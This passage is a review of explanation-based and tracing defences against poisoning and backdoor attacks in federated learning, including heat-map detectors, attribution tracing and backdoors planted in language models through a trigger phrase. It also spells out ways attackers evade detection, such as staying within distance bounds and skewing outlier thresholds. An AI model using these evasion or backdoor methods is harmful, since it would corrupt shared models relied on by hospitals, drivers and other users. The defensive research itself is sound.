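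Here $\phi_i$ is the participant's list of SHAP scores, $\phi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference list, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the reference list, treated as a vector, has length 10 and the participant's list is a distance of 2 from it, the stability score is about 0.8. The server discards any participant whose stability score is more than two standard deviations below the average. It weights the rest by their stability, their accuracy on the validation set and the square root of the amount of data they hold.

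In a test by Singh and colleagues with 100 participants, the backdoor succeeded 87.3% of the time with plain averaging, 45.2% with Krum, 15.3% with FLTrust, 12.8% with FLAME and 8.7% with ZTA-FL. The share of malicious participants is unclear because the paper gives it as 20% in the text and 30% in the results table.

That is the best result in their comparison, but it is not clear how much comes from SHAP. ZTA-FL also checks each device's identity with a security chip, has participants train on adversarial examples, and uses validation accuracy in its weights. Singh and colleagues measured the separate effects of these components only on accuracy. Adding the SHAP-based step raised accuracy under poisoning from 67.8% to 91.4%, but the starting figure is the one they report for label flipping with 30% malicious participants. They do not break down the backdoor result in the same way or describe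 the trigger, so it is unclear whether the validation set contained anything resembling it.

The rule for discarding participants has the same weakness as MOAT's z-scores. In any set of numbers, at most one in five can be two standard deviations or more below the average. If 30 of 100 participants are malicious and the server calculates the average and standard deviation over all 100, it can discard at most 20 in one round. ZTA-FL partly makes up for this by keeping a trust score for each participant and quarantining those whose score falls too low.

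Singh and colleagues support their approach with a theorem that the server filters out a poisoned update with a probability above 75% if the update is large enough. The proof assumes the point in dispute, that every poisoned update shifts the SHAP scores by at least a fixed amount relative to its size. The 75% figure comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at least three quarters of honest participants lie within two standard deviations of their average. That guarantee limits false alarms but does not establish how many attackers the server catches.

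In their test of this assumption, attackers who had to keep their SHAP scores stable reduced the model's accuracy by 12.3%, compared with 32.1% for attackers without this restriction. This is good evidence that, for general sabotage, damage is associated with changed attributions. But an attacker who plants a backdoor wants accuracy to stay the same, so the experiment does not show that keeping SHAP scores stable would weaken a backdoor. When attackers planted a backdoor without falsifying any labels, its success rate was 18.4%, about twice that of the ordinary backdoor.

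### A reason to give the excluded participant

Explanations may be useful even if they catch no more attackers than other methods. Krum can show a hospital only that its update was too far from the others. SHERPA could show that the hospital's model identifies one disease using features that other models associate with another. An honest hospital might then discover that somebody had entered the wrong codes in its database. If the hospital is malicious, the same evidence reveals which classes it was targeting, and Sandeepa and colleagues argue that an organisation could use this to prevent further attacks. The reviewers who accepted their paper for a 2024 IEEE security symposium gave this evidence as one of two reasons.

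*RAB$^2$-DEF* (2024) describes a similar benefit for participants. It compares explanations of the models' answers on validation examples, and a participant can use the same explanations to understand why the server accepted or rejected its model. In one example with a handwritten digit, the honest models relied on the informative parts of the digit. The explanations for the malicious models, including one with a backdoor that used a cross-shaped pattern, looked noticeably different.

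Such evidence shows that a model differs from others, but the difference may be innocent. A hospital with unusual patients could receive the same explanation as an attacker, and would have to persuade the operator that its data are genuine without showing them to anyone. Sandeepa and colleagues did not test whether operators or participants could judge these cases correctly from SHAP scores. Sharing the evidence may also be risky, since Singh and colleagues warn that SHAP values computed on a common validation set could reveal how features are distributed in the data.

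## The case for comparing heat maps and local approximations

With image models, a server can compare participants without computing thousands of SHAP scores for each. It can give every participant's model the same picture and check whether the models all respond to the same part of it. Researchers who favour this approach argue that a malicious update can have weights close to the honest ones and still produce a visibly different heat map. Most of their evidence comes from attacks meant to ruin the shared model, although a few defences have been tested against backdoors with triggers.

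### One picture, one heat map per model

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GradCAM-AE*, start from an attack designed to defeat filters that measure distances between updates. The attacker intercepts honest updates and looks for weights $w'$ that solve

$$\max_{w'} \; F(w_{t+1}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w' - w_{t+1} \rVert \le r$$

where $F$ is the shared model's error on everyone's data, $w_{t+1}$ is the shared model after averaging, and $r$ is a distance small enough to look normal. The attacker therefore does as much damage as it can without standing out.

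GradCAM-AE compares models using heat maps instead of distances between weights. In each round, the server picks one image at random from its test set, such as a photo of a bird, and runs every participant's model on it. It then computes a Grad-CAM heat map from each model's last convolutional layer, so it gets 20 maps for the same photo from 20 participants' models.

To find the maps that do not fit, the server trains an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it. An autoencoder learns to reproduce common patterns well and rare ones badly. The server measures how badly it reproduces participant $i$'s map:

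$$R_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} \bigl| L_i(x,y) - L'_i(x,y) \bigr|$$

Here $L_i$ is the original map, $L'_i$ the reproduction and $Z$ the number of cells. A participant is suspect if its error is above the threshold

$$\delta = \bar{R} + \alpha\,\sigma_R$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of all participants' errors in that round. Zheng and colleagues chose the multiple $\alpha$ by experiment. The server cannot keep malicious maps out of the autoencoder's training because it does not yet know which they are, so the method needs them to be rare.

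A vote is meant to reduce false alarms. Every third round, the server excludes participants it has flagged in at least two of the last three rounds. In the other rounds, it excludes whoever it has just flagged. The formula for the vote is reversed and would keep the participants it should exclude, but the text makes the intention clear. An earlier version without the vote, GCAMA, appeared in a four-page paper by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning Using Gradient-Weighted Class Activation Mapping*.

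### Choosing the threshold

Suppose ten participants send updates. Eight are honest, four with a reconstruction error of 0.01 and four with 0.03, and two are malicious, each with an error of 0.22. The mean error is 0.06 and the standard deviation is about 0.0805. The server flags any update whose error exceeds the mean by more than $\alpha$ standard deviations. With $\alpha = 1$ the threshold is about 0.14, and the server flags both attackers. With $\alpha = 2$ it is about 0.221, and the server flags nobody, although the malicious errors are eleven times the honest average.

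The attackers escape detection because their own errors raise the mean and the standard deviation, which is also a problem with MOAT's z-scores. If eight of 20 participants were attackers with equal errors, those errors would be at most 1.22 standard deviations above the mean.

A low multiple can flag many honest participants when nobody is attacking. Zheng and colleagues assume that the errors roughly follow a normal distribution. If so, $\alpha = 1$ would flag about 16% of honest participants in such a round, and $\alpha = 2$ about 2%. Attackers push the threshold up, which reduces these false alarms. Zheng and colleagues report detection rates only from experiments with attackers, so those rates may understate how often the method would exclude honest participants in ordinary use.

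### Results against sabotage

The main experiments ran for 100 rounds with 18 honest participants and two malicious ones. They used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. For uneven data, the Dirichlet parameter was 0.5. Each cell in the table shows two percentages, the true positive rate followed by the precision (the share of flagged participants that were malicious). The middle column shows the results of applying Krum to the heat maps instead of the weights.

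| Data | Multi-Krum | Krum on heat maps | GradCAM-AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even | 4.5 / 9.0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 8.5 / 8.5 | 62.5 / 62.5 | 100 / 94.3 |
| Traffic signs, even | 4.5 / 9.0 | 62.5 / 62.5 | 100 / 100 |
| Traffic signs, uneven | 4.5 / 8.0 | 55.0 / 55.0 | 100 / 99.0 |

Random flagging would have a precision of 10%, so Multi-Krum did slightly worse than chance. The attack was built to defeat this kind of filter. Judging by the figures, Multi-Krum also excluded only about one participant per round in three of the four rows, so it could catch at most half of the attackers there.

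The middle column is the best evidence for heat maps. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, a rule based on neighbours caught 62.5% of malicious updates when it compared heat maps and 8.5% when it compared weights. The autoencoder raised this to 100%, with a false positive rate that works out at about 1.6%.

GradCAM-AE also caught every attacker in the same four settings with a different network, MobileNetV3-Large. It caught 95.5% of attackers who altered 20% of the model's weights and all of those who altered half. Very uneven data was a bigger problem. The shared model's accuracy was 60% with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, compared with 83% at 0.5, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to missed attackers.

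In all of these tests the attacker wanted to lower the shared model's accuracy. Zheng and colleagues accept that backdoors are harder to detect and leave them to future work. They expect a backdoor to change the heat maps too, but do not test this. *Edge-Based Detection of Label Flipping Attacks in Federated Learning Using Explainable AI* (2025) presents another Grad-CAM defence, which targets label flipping.

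Like Sandeepa and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues do not compare their method with a simple accuracy check, even though their server already had 10,000 labelled test images for CIFAR-10.

### LayerCAM-AE

Grad-CAM sometimes produces a blank map for an honest participant's model. In one round with very uneven data, this happened to four of 21 honest participants, and the detector wrongly flagged them as attackers. *A Novel Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces Grad-CAM with LayerCAM and keeps the autoencoder, the threshold and the vote.

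Instead of one averaged weight per channel, LayerCAM gives each position its own weight:

$$\alpha^c_{k,ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right), \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha^c_{k,ij}\, A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

Suppose a channel has four positions with gradients of 0.8, −0.4, −0.4 and 0, and it is active only at the first position, with a value of 1. The gradients average to zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight. If the same happens in every channel, the map is blank. LayerCAM keeps the 0.8 at the first position.

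The tests had 21 honest participants and three attackers, who again wanted to lower accuracy. The datasets were SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100, each tested with even and uneven data and two types of network. LayerCAM-AE caught every attacker without a false alarm in all eight combinations. GradCAM-AE did almost as well in most of them, but on uneven data with the RegNetY network its true positive rate fell to 84.8% on SVHN and 82.8% on CIFAR-100.

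In one experiment, the three attackers each had an average reconstruction error of 0.214, while the honest participants had 0.006 or 0.007. Despite this large gap, the attackers were only 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so a cutoff of 3 standard deviations above the mean would miss all of them.

*Exploring Visual Explanations for Defending Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the work, tests several multiples. Detection was perfect at multiples from 1 to 2. At 2.5 the true positive rate fell to 83.3%, close to the calculated point of failure, and at 0.5 the server flagged 31.9% of honest participants. The best multiple therefore depends on the number of attackers, which is not available to the server.

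This makes another result from Zheng and colleagues puzzling. When they raised the number of attackers from three to 12 out of 24, the shared model's accuracy never fell by more than 8.1 percentage points. Twelve attackers with equal errors would be only one standard deviation above the mean, so a cutoff at the recommended 1 to 2 standard deviations should miss most of them. Zheng and colleagues give no detection rates for this test, and they say elsewhere that the method needs attackers to be a minority.

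The longer version also includes a harder data set, Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and reports a true positive rate of 92.8%. The paper gives a false positive rate of 23.8%, but also reports that 98.8% of all decisions were correct, which would put the false positive rate below 2%. False positives can occur when the server's test image shows a class that an honest participant has never trained on, because that participant's model may then produce an unusual map. This will happen often when there are many classes and the data is uneven.

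### Comparing local approximations

*RAB²-DEF* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera, 2024) uses a different type of explanation, called local linear explanations, and does not rely on a single image. These explanations approximate a complicated model with a simple formula that holds only near one input. A typical method hides or alters parts of a picture in many ways, records how the model's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights serve as importance scores for the parts.

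The server computes these scores on its own clean images for every participant's model. If $A_{i,v}$ contains the scores for participant $i$ on image $v$, the participant's overall score is its average cosine similarity to the others, added up over all images:

$$s_i = \sum_v \operatorname*{mean}_{j}\; \cos(A_{i,v}, A_{j,v})$$

A participant whose model relies on the same parts of the pictures as everyone else's gets a high score. The server then calculates how far each participant falls short of the best one, $d_i = \max_j s_j - s_i$. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues assume that these shortfalls follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. A standard rule for outliers then excludes participant $i$ if

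$$d_i \;\ge\; \left(\ln 4 + 1.5 \ln 3\right)\bar{d} \;\approx\; 3.03\,\bar{d}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average shortfall. Participants with a shortfall below about a tenth of the average count double when the server combines the updates.

Suppose ten participants have shortfalls of 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 20. The average is 3 and the cut-off is 9.1, so the server excludes only the last participant. The first participant counts double and gets 20% of the total weight, and the other eight get 10% each.

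The server does not need to know the number of attackers in advance, but attackers also influence this cut-off. If honest participants have shortfalls near zero and all attackers have the same large shortfall, the rule stops working once attackers make up more than about a third of the participants. If the exponential assumption is correct, the server excludes about 5% of honest participants when there is no attack.

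### Tests with a cross and a white square

The backdoor tests used fixed patterns as triggers, with a small black cross on handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, and a white square of five by five pixels on CIFAR-10 images. The server held back 20% of each test set for its explanations, which gave it 8,000 digits and 2,000 images for each of the other tasks. None of these images needed to contain the trigger.

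The table shows the attack success rate followed by the clean accuracy, in per cent. DDaBA, an earlier defence by the same group, ranks participants by their models' accuracy on the server's images. The robust learning rate reverses the change to a weight when too few participants agree on its direction.

| Defence | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100 / 96.0 | 99 / 86.7 | 99 / 83.3 |
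| DDaBA | 27.4 / 96.0 | 31.4 / 86.0 | 28.9 / 83.5 |
| Norm clipping | 5.5 / 95.9 | 7.1 / 85.6 | 8.0 / 82.9 |
| Median | 1.6 / 92.4 | 2.0 / 83.8 | 1.7 / 82.0 |
| Robust learning rate | 0.9 / 92.7 | 0.9 / 86.0 | 1.0 / 82.4 |
| RAB²-DEF | 1.0 / 96.1 | 0.9 / 86.9 | 0.9 / 86.0 |

RAB²-DEF almost eliminated the backdoor and had the highest clean accuracy in every column. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues conclude that it outperforms all the alternatives, although the robust learning rate was slightly better at stopping the backdoor on digits. The main advantage of RAB²-DEF over that method and the median is that it does not reduce accuracy.

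The comparison with DDaBA is especially informative because DDaBA differs from RAB²-DEF mainly in ranking participants by accuracy instead of by explanations. The two defences performed almost equally well against label flipping. On digits, the shared model's accuracy was 98.53% with DDaBA and 98.55% with RAB²-DEF, compared with 42.1% for plain averaging. A server operator who has labelled images and only wants to stop sabotage may therefore gain little from explanations. Against backdoors, however, ranking by explanations cut the success rate from around 30% to around 1%.

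However, this backdoor was easy to stop. The median reduced its success rate to 2% or less, although it gave no protection against the repeated fixed-pattern attack in Dao and colleagues' tests. Norm clipping also worked well, which suggests that the attackers scaled up their updates, as in the model replacement attack that Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe.

Scaling could also explain why the malicious models were easy to recognise. A model that the server rebuilds from a greatly enlarged update may behave strangely on all inputs, with or without a trigger. Two results are consistent with this. The malicious model's explanation stood out even on a clean digit, which a model with a well-hidden backdoor should still classify correctly. DDaBA, which checks accuracy, also excluded an average of 3.4 to 3.8 malicious participants per round, apparently out of five, although a well-hidden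 backdoor should pass such a check. The experiment shows that RAB²-DEF can stop this attack, but not that the explanations revealed the backdoor itself.

### Honest participants with poor data

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues also wanted to protect what they call poor clients, honest participants whose data are skewed towards certain labels or features. A filter based on accuracy tends to exclude these clients because their models do badly on the server's images. A filter based on explanations might be fairer to them. In the example with a handwritten 0, a poor client's model highlighted the digit's outline less clearly than a regular client's model did, but still in roughly the right place.

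During the backdoor attack, DDaBA excluded an average of 1.20 poor clients per round on digits, 0.98 on clothing and 1.72 on CIFAR-10. RAB²-DEF excluded 0.20, 0.25 and 0.31. It also caught more attackers than DDaBA, with averages of 4.65, 4.35 and 4.18 per round. A server cannot improve both results just by making a filter stricter or more lenient.

The benefit to the poor clients is harder to judge. On CIFAR-10 under the backdoor attack, their average accuracy was 70.1% with DDaBA and 85.2% with RAB²-DEF. But Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues assumed that an excluded client would use only the model it had trained alone. A server could ignore a client's update and still send it the shared model, and the client would then lose much less accuracy. The paper also does not specify how skewed the poor clients' data were, so it is unclear how RAB²-DEF would treat a hospital with very unusual patients.

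### Later defences that target triggers

*DeTrigger* (2024) looks for the trigger more directly. It uses gradients to measure how a model responds to changes in its input, as attackers do to create adversarial examples, and tries to isolate the features that a trigger depends on. The server does not have to test each model on a list of known triggers.

Of the defences tested against trigger attacks, *FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025) is the most similar to GradCAM-AE. It compares activation maps, the raw outputs of a network's layers, whereas Grad-CAM weights them by their importance to a class. The server feeds the models a small set of clean images, which Ben Ghali and colleagues call the "trigger set" even though the images do not contain the attacker's trigger.

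FL-CLEANER also trains its autoencoder differently. Before federated learning begins, the server trains its own copy of the model on 250 images and records the activation maps at several stages. The autoencoder learns from these maps, so attackers cannot influence what it treats as normal.

In place of a threshold based on the mean, the server sorts participants by reconstruction error and looks for a gap. It accepts the participant with the lowest error, then the next, and stops when the step to the next error is larger than

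$$\delta = 0.3\,\bigl(\max_i R_i - \min_i R_i\bigr)$$

In the earlier example with errors of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.22, the largest permitted step is 0.063. The step from 0.03 to 0.22 is larger, so the server stops at 0.03 and excludes both attackers, whom the threshold with $\alpha = 2$ missed. Without the attackers, the permitted step shrinks to 0.006, and the server excludes the four honest participants with an error of 0.03. Large gaps are less likely when there are many participants. Ben Ghali and colleagues had 50 in each round, and their server excluded fewer than 1% of honest participants when there was no attack.

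They tested DBA, which divides the trigger among attackers, and Neurotoxin, which hides the backdoor in weights that honest participants rarely change. The trigger was a 10×10-pixel white square, 30% of participants were malicious, and the data were moderately uneven. The table shows the attack success rate followed by the clean accuracy after 50 rounds, in per cent.

| Attack and data | No defence | FLAME | FL-CLEANER |
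|---|---|---|---|
| DBA, digits | 95.4 / 21.2 | 0.0 / 9.8 | 0.2 / 95.0 |
| Neurotoxin, digits | 9.1 / 92.8 | 0.0 / 16.8 | 0.0 / 95.1 |
| DBA, clothing | 6.1 / 65.8 | 9.1 / 42.1 | 0.2 / 67.2 |
| Neurotoxin, clothing | 100 / 59.6 | 23.4 / 54.1 | 0.3 / 69.1 |

FL-CLEANER kept the success rate below 1% in every row, but several of the attacks were poor examples of a backdoor. Two barely worked even without a defence. DBA on digits did work, but it reduced the shared model's clean accuracy to 21.2%, which any operator would notice. Neurotoxin on clothing is the most convincing test, because without a defence the trigger always worked and the model remained usable. Even there, clean accuracy was almost ten points lower than with FL-CLEANER, so the malicious models may have stood out because of the general damage they did.

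## The case for tracing a wrong prediction back to a participant

SHAP scores and heat maps show which parts of an input mattered to a prediction. An operator whose model has just misread a stop sign may care more about which participant caused the error. Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023) argue in *TraceFL* that ordinary explanation methods do not answer that question, because they explain a single model, whereas the shared model combines many. Someone would therefore have to find the suspicious participant before explaining its model could help.

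Tracing suits backdoors discovered after deployment because the server then has an input it lacked during training. If a car fails to stop at a stop sign with a yellow note on it, the car's camera has recorded a picture that contains the trigger. An investigator can use the picture and the wrong prediction to work out which participants made that prediction more likely, without knowing that the note is the trigger.

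### FedDefender

In *FedDefender* (2023), Gill, Anwar and Gulzar try to identify the attacker before the server combines the updates. They borrow differential testing from software engineering, where a tester runs several comparable programs on the same input and looks for one that behaves differently. The server runs every participant's model on randomly generated images, so it needs no real data. For each image, it records which neurons are active in each model and picks the participant whose pattern differs most from the others. A participant's suspicion score is the share of images on which the server picked that participant.

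Suppose there are ten participants and the server uses 100 images. It picks participant 3 sixty times, and participants 1 and 7 twenty times each. With a threshold of 0.5, it excludes participant 3. It keeps participants 1 and 7, but gives each only 80% of the weight that the participant with the least data would normally get.

In the experiments, the researchers divided MNIST or Fashion-MNIST pictures at random among 20 or 30 participants, and one attacker per round planted a four-by-four-pixel trigger in its pictures. FedDefender reduced the attack success rate to about 10% without lowering clean accuracy, while norm clipping gave no protection. However, the attack worked only because the attacker claimed to have 20 times as much data as it had. The backdoor failed when the attacker reported the true amount, so a server that gave all participants equal weight would probably have stopped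 it without examining any neurons.

The comparison also relies on honest models behaving alike. In the TraceFL experiments, Gill and colleagues tested FedDebug, the method FedDefender builds on, on image classifiers where one participant in ten had flipped labels. FedDebug identified the right participant 32% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. It never identified the right participant on two medical image datasets that were split very unevenly among participants (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3).

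FedDefender identifies a participant but does not explain any particular wrong prediction. *FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes "attack provenance", which detects attackers during training and describes when and how they attacked, but it does not explain particular wrong predictions either.

### One neuron, three participants

TraceFL starts from a specific prediction and relies on the arithmetic of federated averaging. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs before applying a function such as ReLU. Because each weight in the shared model is an average of the participants' weights, the sum can be split between them:

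$$w \cdot z = \Bigl(\sum_k p_k w_k\Bigr) \cdot z = \sum_k p_k\,(w_k \cdot z)$$

Here $z$ is the list of inputs to the neuron, $w_k$ contains participant $k$'s weights for that neuron, and $p_k$ is the participant's share of the average.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, one for the shape of a road sign and one for a sticker. A clean sign produces the inputs (1, 0), and a sign with a sticker produces (1, 2). Participant C has planted a backdoor.

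| Participant | Share | Weights | Contribution, clean sign | Contribution, sign with sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.2 | (0.2, 2.4) | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Shared model | 1.0 | (0.26, 0.47) | 0.26 | 1.20 |

C has the smallest share of the average, yet it supplies 1.00 of the neuron's 1.20 output when the sticker is present. It contributes less than any other participant on the clean sign, so an investigator without a picture of the sign with the sticker would have no reason to suspect it.

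A neuron's output may not matter to the prediction, so TraceFL multiplies each contribution by the gradient of the predicted class's score, much as Grad-CAM weights its channels. If the gradient is 0.5, C receives 0.5 for this neuron, A receives 0.1 and B receives nothing. TraceFL adds up these values over all active neurons, giving later layers more weight, and converts the totals into scores that add up to one. It identifies the participant with the highest score as the most responsible.

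The split is exact for a single neuron but not for the whole network, because the inputs $z$ come from earlier layers, which also mix everyone's weights. If C's weights in an early layer create the signal for the sticker and later layers only pass it on, A and B will still get part of the blame because their weights are in those later layers too.

The server needs no training data to trace a prediction, only the models that participants sent in the round it is tracing. TraceFL can therefore assign responsibility only to participants in that round. If an attacker planted a lasting backdoor 50 rounds earlier, the honest participants in the latest round started from weights that already contained it, and the attacker's model may not be in that round's average.

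### How well neuron tracing works

Gill and colleagues first used TraceFL to trace correct predictions by image and text classifiers, with 100 to 1,000 participants and usually ten in each round. It identified the right participant 99% of the time. They counted an answer as right if the identified participant had training examples of the predicted class. This test is lenient, because when five of ten participants have such examples, a random guess is right half the time.

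In the stricter test, on wrong predictions, one of ten participants had flipped labels, for example marking tissue associated with cancer as fat. TraceFL identified that participant in 99.3% of cases across 18 combinations of data sets and degrees of unevenness, taking 3.7 seconds on average. This is strong evidence that it can find a single faulty participant in the current round, but the fault was label flipping rather than a backdoor with a trigger.

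### Extending the method to language models

*ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extends tracing to language models and tests it with triggers. It traces a whole response instead of a single class. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so ProToken calculates each participant's contribution to every token and adds them up. To save computation, it examines only two kinds of layer in the last few blocks of the network, where the processing is most specific to the task. In each of these layers, it applies the participant's weights to the shared model's inputs and multiplies the result by the gradient of the chosen token's score.

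In the main experiment, two of six participants trained their models to answer any prompt containing a nonsense phrase with a fixed refusal. The models had between 270 million and one billion weights, and the training data covered medicine, finance, mathematics and programming. ProToken traced the refusal to one of the two attackers 98.6% of the time on average. With 55 participants, 25 of them malicious, it was right 92% of the time for one model and 95% for another.

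Naming any one of the attackers counted as correct, so guessing would have been right 33% of the time in the small experiment and about 45% in the large one. The gradients are essential. When Gill and colleagues traced responses through one layer at a time, average accuracy was 66% with gradients and 36% without them, barely better than guessing. They used only five test inputs in each main configuration.

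The final scores make the evidence look more decisive than it is. ProToken converts the totals with the softmax function, which magnifies differences exponentially, so a participant whose total is 10 higher than another's gets a score about 22,000 times as large. The scores also always add up to one across the participants, with no share for the original model. ProToken will therefore name a participant even if a harmful answer comes from what the model learned before federated training began.

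### Searching the stored updates

An investigator who wants to find an attacker from an earlier round needs a record of past updates. In FLForensics, a method from Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, the server stores the shared model and all participants' updates at regular intervals. When someone reports a misclassified input $x$ with the wrong answer $y^*$, the server gives participant $i$ the influence score

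$$s_i = -\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y^*; w_t) \cdot u_i^t$$

The sum covers the stored rounds in which the participant took part, $u_i^t$ is the participant's update in round $t$, and $\eta_t$ is the server's step size. The loss $\ell$ is low when the model confidently gives the wrong answer, so an update that points against the gradient of $\ell$ makes that answer more likely and raises the participant's score.

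This score alone would wrongly implicate some honest participants. Suppose the model mistook a car for a bird. A participant whose photographs are mostly of birds pushes the model towards predicting "bird" for almost any image, including this one. Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second score, $s'_i$, for an image of random noise labelled "bird". The honest participant scores high on both images, while an attacker whose backdoor responds to a trigger scores high only on the car.

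The server clusters participants by their two scores and treats every cluster with a positive average $s_i$ as suspect. It then compares each suspect cluster's ratio of $s'_i$ to $s_i$ with the ratio for all suspect clusters combined. Suppose ten attackers average 10 on the car and 1 on the noise, while ten bird photographers average 8 and 12. The combined ratio is 13/18, or 0.72. The attackers' ratio is 0.1 and the photographers' is 1.5, so the server flags only the attackers as malicious, because only their ratio is below the combined one.

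Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on four image data sets and one of tweets, with 20% of participants malicious. In the first of their two trigger attacks, malicious participants trained on poisoned data without enlarging their updates. In the second, they calculated updates that stayed close to the honest ones. On CIFAR-10, the second attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, even when the server used FLAME or FLTrust. FLForensics correctly classified 98% to 100% of participants under the trigger attacks and 95% to 100% under an edge-case attack. Without the noise image, it misclassified ten of the 80 honest participants as malicious under both trigger attacks on CIFAR-10.

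Tracing became less accurate when attackers diluted their attack, although this also made the backdoor less effective. Jia and colleagues support the method with a theorem, but it assumes something close to what an investigator needs to find out, namely that in every stored round a malicious update favours the wrong answer at least as much as any honest update does.

These experiments needed little storage because the networks were small. For CIFAR-10, 150 stored rounds with 100 participants took up 15 gigabytes. At four bytes per weight, the same record for a model with a billion weights would need about 60 terabytes. Storing only ten rounds would reduce this to four terabytes, and on CIFAR-10 ten rounds were enough to classify 97% of participants correctly.

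A server that uses secure aggregation has no individual updates to store. If a server does store individual updates, anyone who breaks into it after training can obtain them. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), which is about backdoors in code-completion models, notes that tracing in federated learning typically depends on such records and that developers of code models do not keep them.

### Several culprits, or none

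Investigators can also trace an error by removing one participant's influence from the model and checking whether the error disappears. This fails when two participants have the same poisoned data, because removing either one leaves the backdoor in place and neither appears responsible. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by comparing gradients, so that an example's score does not depend on how many copies other participants have.

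UTrace works in a related setting, where data owners train a model jointly under encryption. It compares the gradient of the misclassified input with stored gradients for each owner's training examples. It averages only the most similar ones, so that a lot of clean data cannot hide a few poisoned examples. Rose and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among ten owners and spread the poisoned examples over one to four of them. The table shows the percentage of malicious owners that UTrace flagged at a threshold that allowed about one false accusation per thousand.

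| Attack | 1 malicious owner | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: trigger, false labels | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 95.5 |
| Subpopulation: no trigger, false labels | 72.2 | 63.5 | 47.1 | 24.0 |
| Witches' Brew: no trigger, true labels | 50.0 | 18.8 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Sleeper Agent: trigger, true labels | 35.3 | 26.1 | 16.0 | 0.2 |

UTrace remained accurate for the simple backdoor, but it missed most attackers who slightly altered their training pictures and kept the correct labels. It was often better at ranking suspects than at deciding which ones to flag. When four data owners used the Witches' Brew attack, UTrace flagged none of them, but the owner it ranked as most suspicious was malicious every time. An investigator could therefore identify one attacker with some confidence, but not the other three.

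There may also be no malicious participant to find. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites an experiment in which honest participants jointly tuned a language model with poisoned examples scattered among their data. The poisoned examples made up less than 10% of the training data, and the backdoor succeeded more than 85% of the time. In such a case, tracing could at best identify participants who had unknowingly collected bad data.

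FLForensics always flags someone as an attacker, even when the error did not come from an attack. Its threshold is a weighted average of the suspect clusters' ratios, so at least one cluster always falls at or below it. In one test where the trigger did not work at all, FLForensics missed all 20 attackers and flagged ten honest participants. Jia and colleagues therefore suggest first checking whether the error looks like the result of an attack. Their check was right for 48 of 50 attacked inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary errors. The check does not help with general sabotage, against which they found FLForensics ineffective.

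Tracing from a wrong prediction begins only after someone notices the model's mistake, and the operator still has to repair the model afterward. In a test with an edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, FLForensics missed two of the 20 attackers. Jia and colleagues then retrained the model without the participants it had identified, which lowered the attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%.

The person who reports the mistake must also be honest. Rose and colleagues warn that a malicious user could submit a made-up error to incriminate a data owner, who might then face legal consequences. They suggest cryptographic commitments as a safeguard, but assume in their own work that reports are genuine.

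## The case against relying on explanations

Defences built on explanations assume that an explanation reflects how the model works, and that a model with a backdoor differs from a clean one in a way an explanation can show. Sceptics doubt both assumptions. Some have shown that popular explanation methods can give the same result for very different models, and others have proved that no practical inspection can reveal certain backdoors.

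### Heat maps of a scrambled network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on the model. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back until every layer was random. They also randomised single layers while keeping the others trained. A map that explains the model should change a great deal, because the randomised network can no longer classify images.

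A separate test used networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new pictures, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on correct labels.

Randomising the network's weights barely changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which traces the gradient back to the pixels and discards negative values on the way. It also barely changed those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Both kinds of map closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. Someone who saw a neat outline of a bird could wrongly conclude that the network had recognised the bird.

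Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed, so the tests do not discredit the federated defences that use Grad-CAM. But passing is weak evidence that a method can detect backdoors, because random weights destroy everything a network has learned, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor tries to leave almost all of it intact. Grad-CAM's maps for a large network also stayed about as close to the originals, by one common measure of image similarity, as those of the two methods that failed.

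A server that compares signed scores could detect a change that a person looking at an explanation map would miss. Adebayo and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After they randomised several blocks of the network, the method's maps still showed the outline of the bird in the image, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals.

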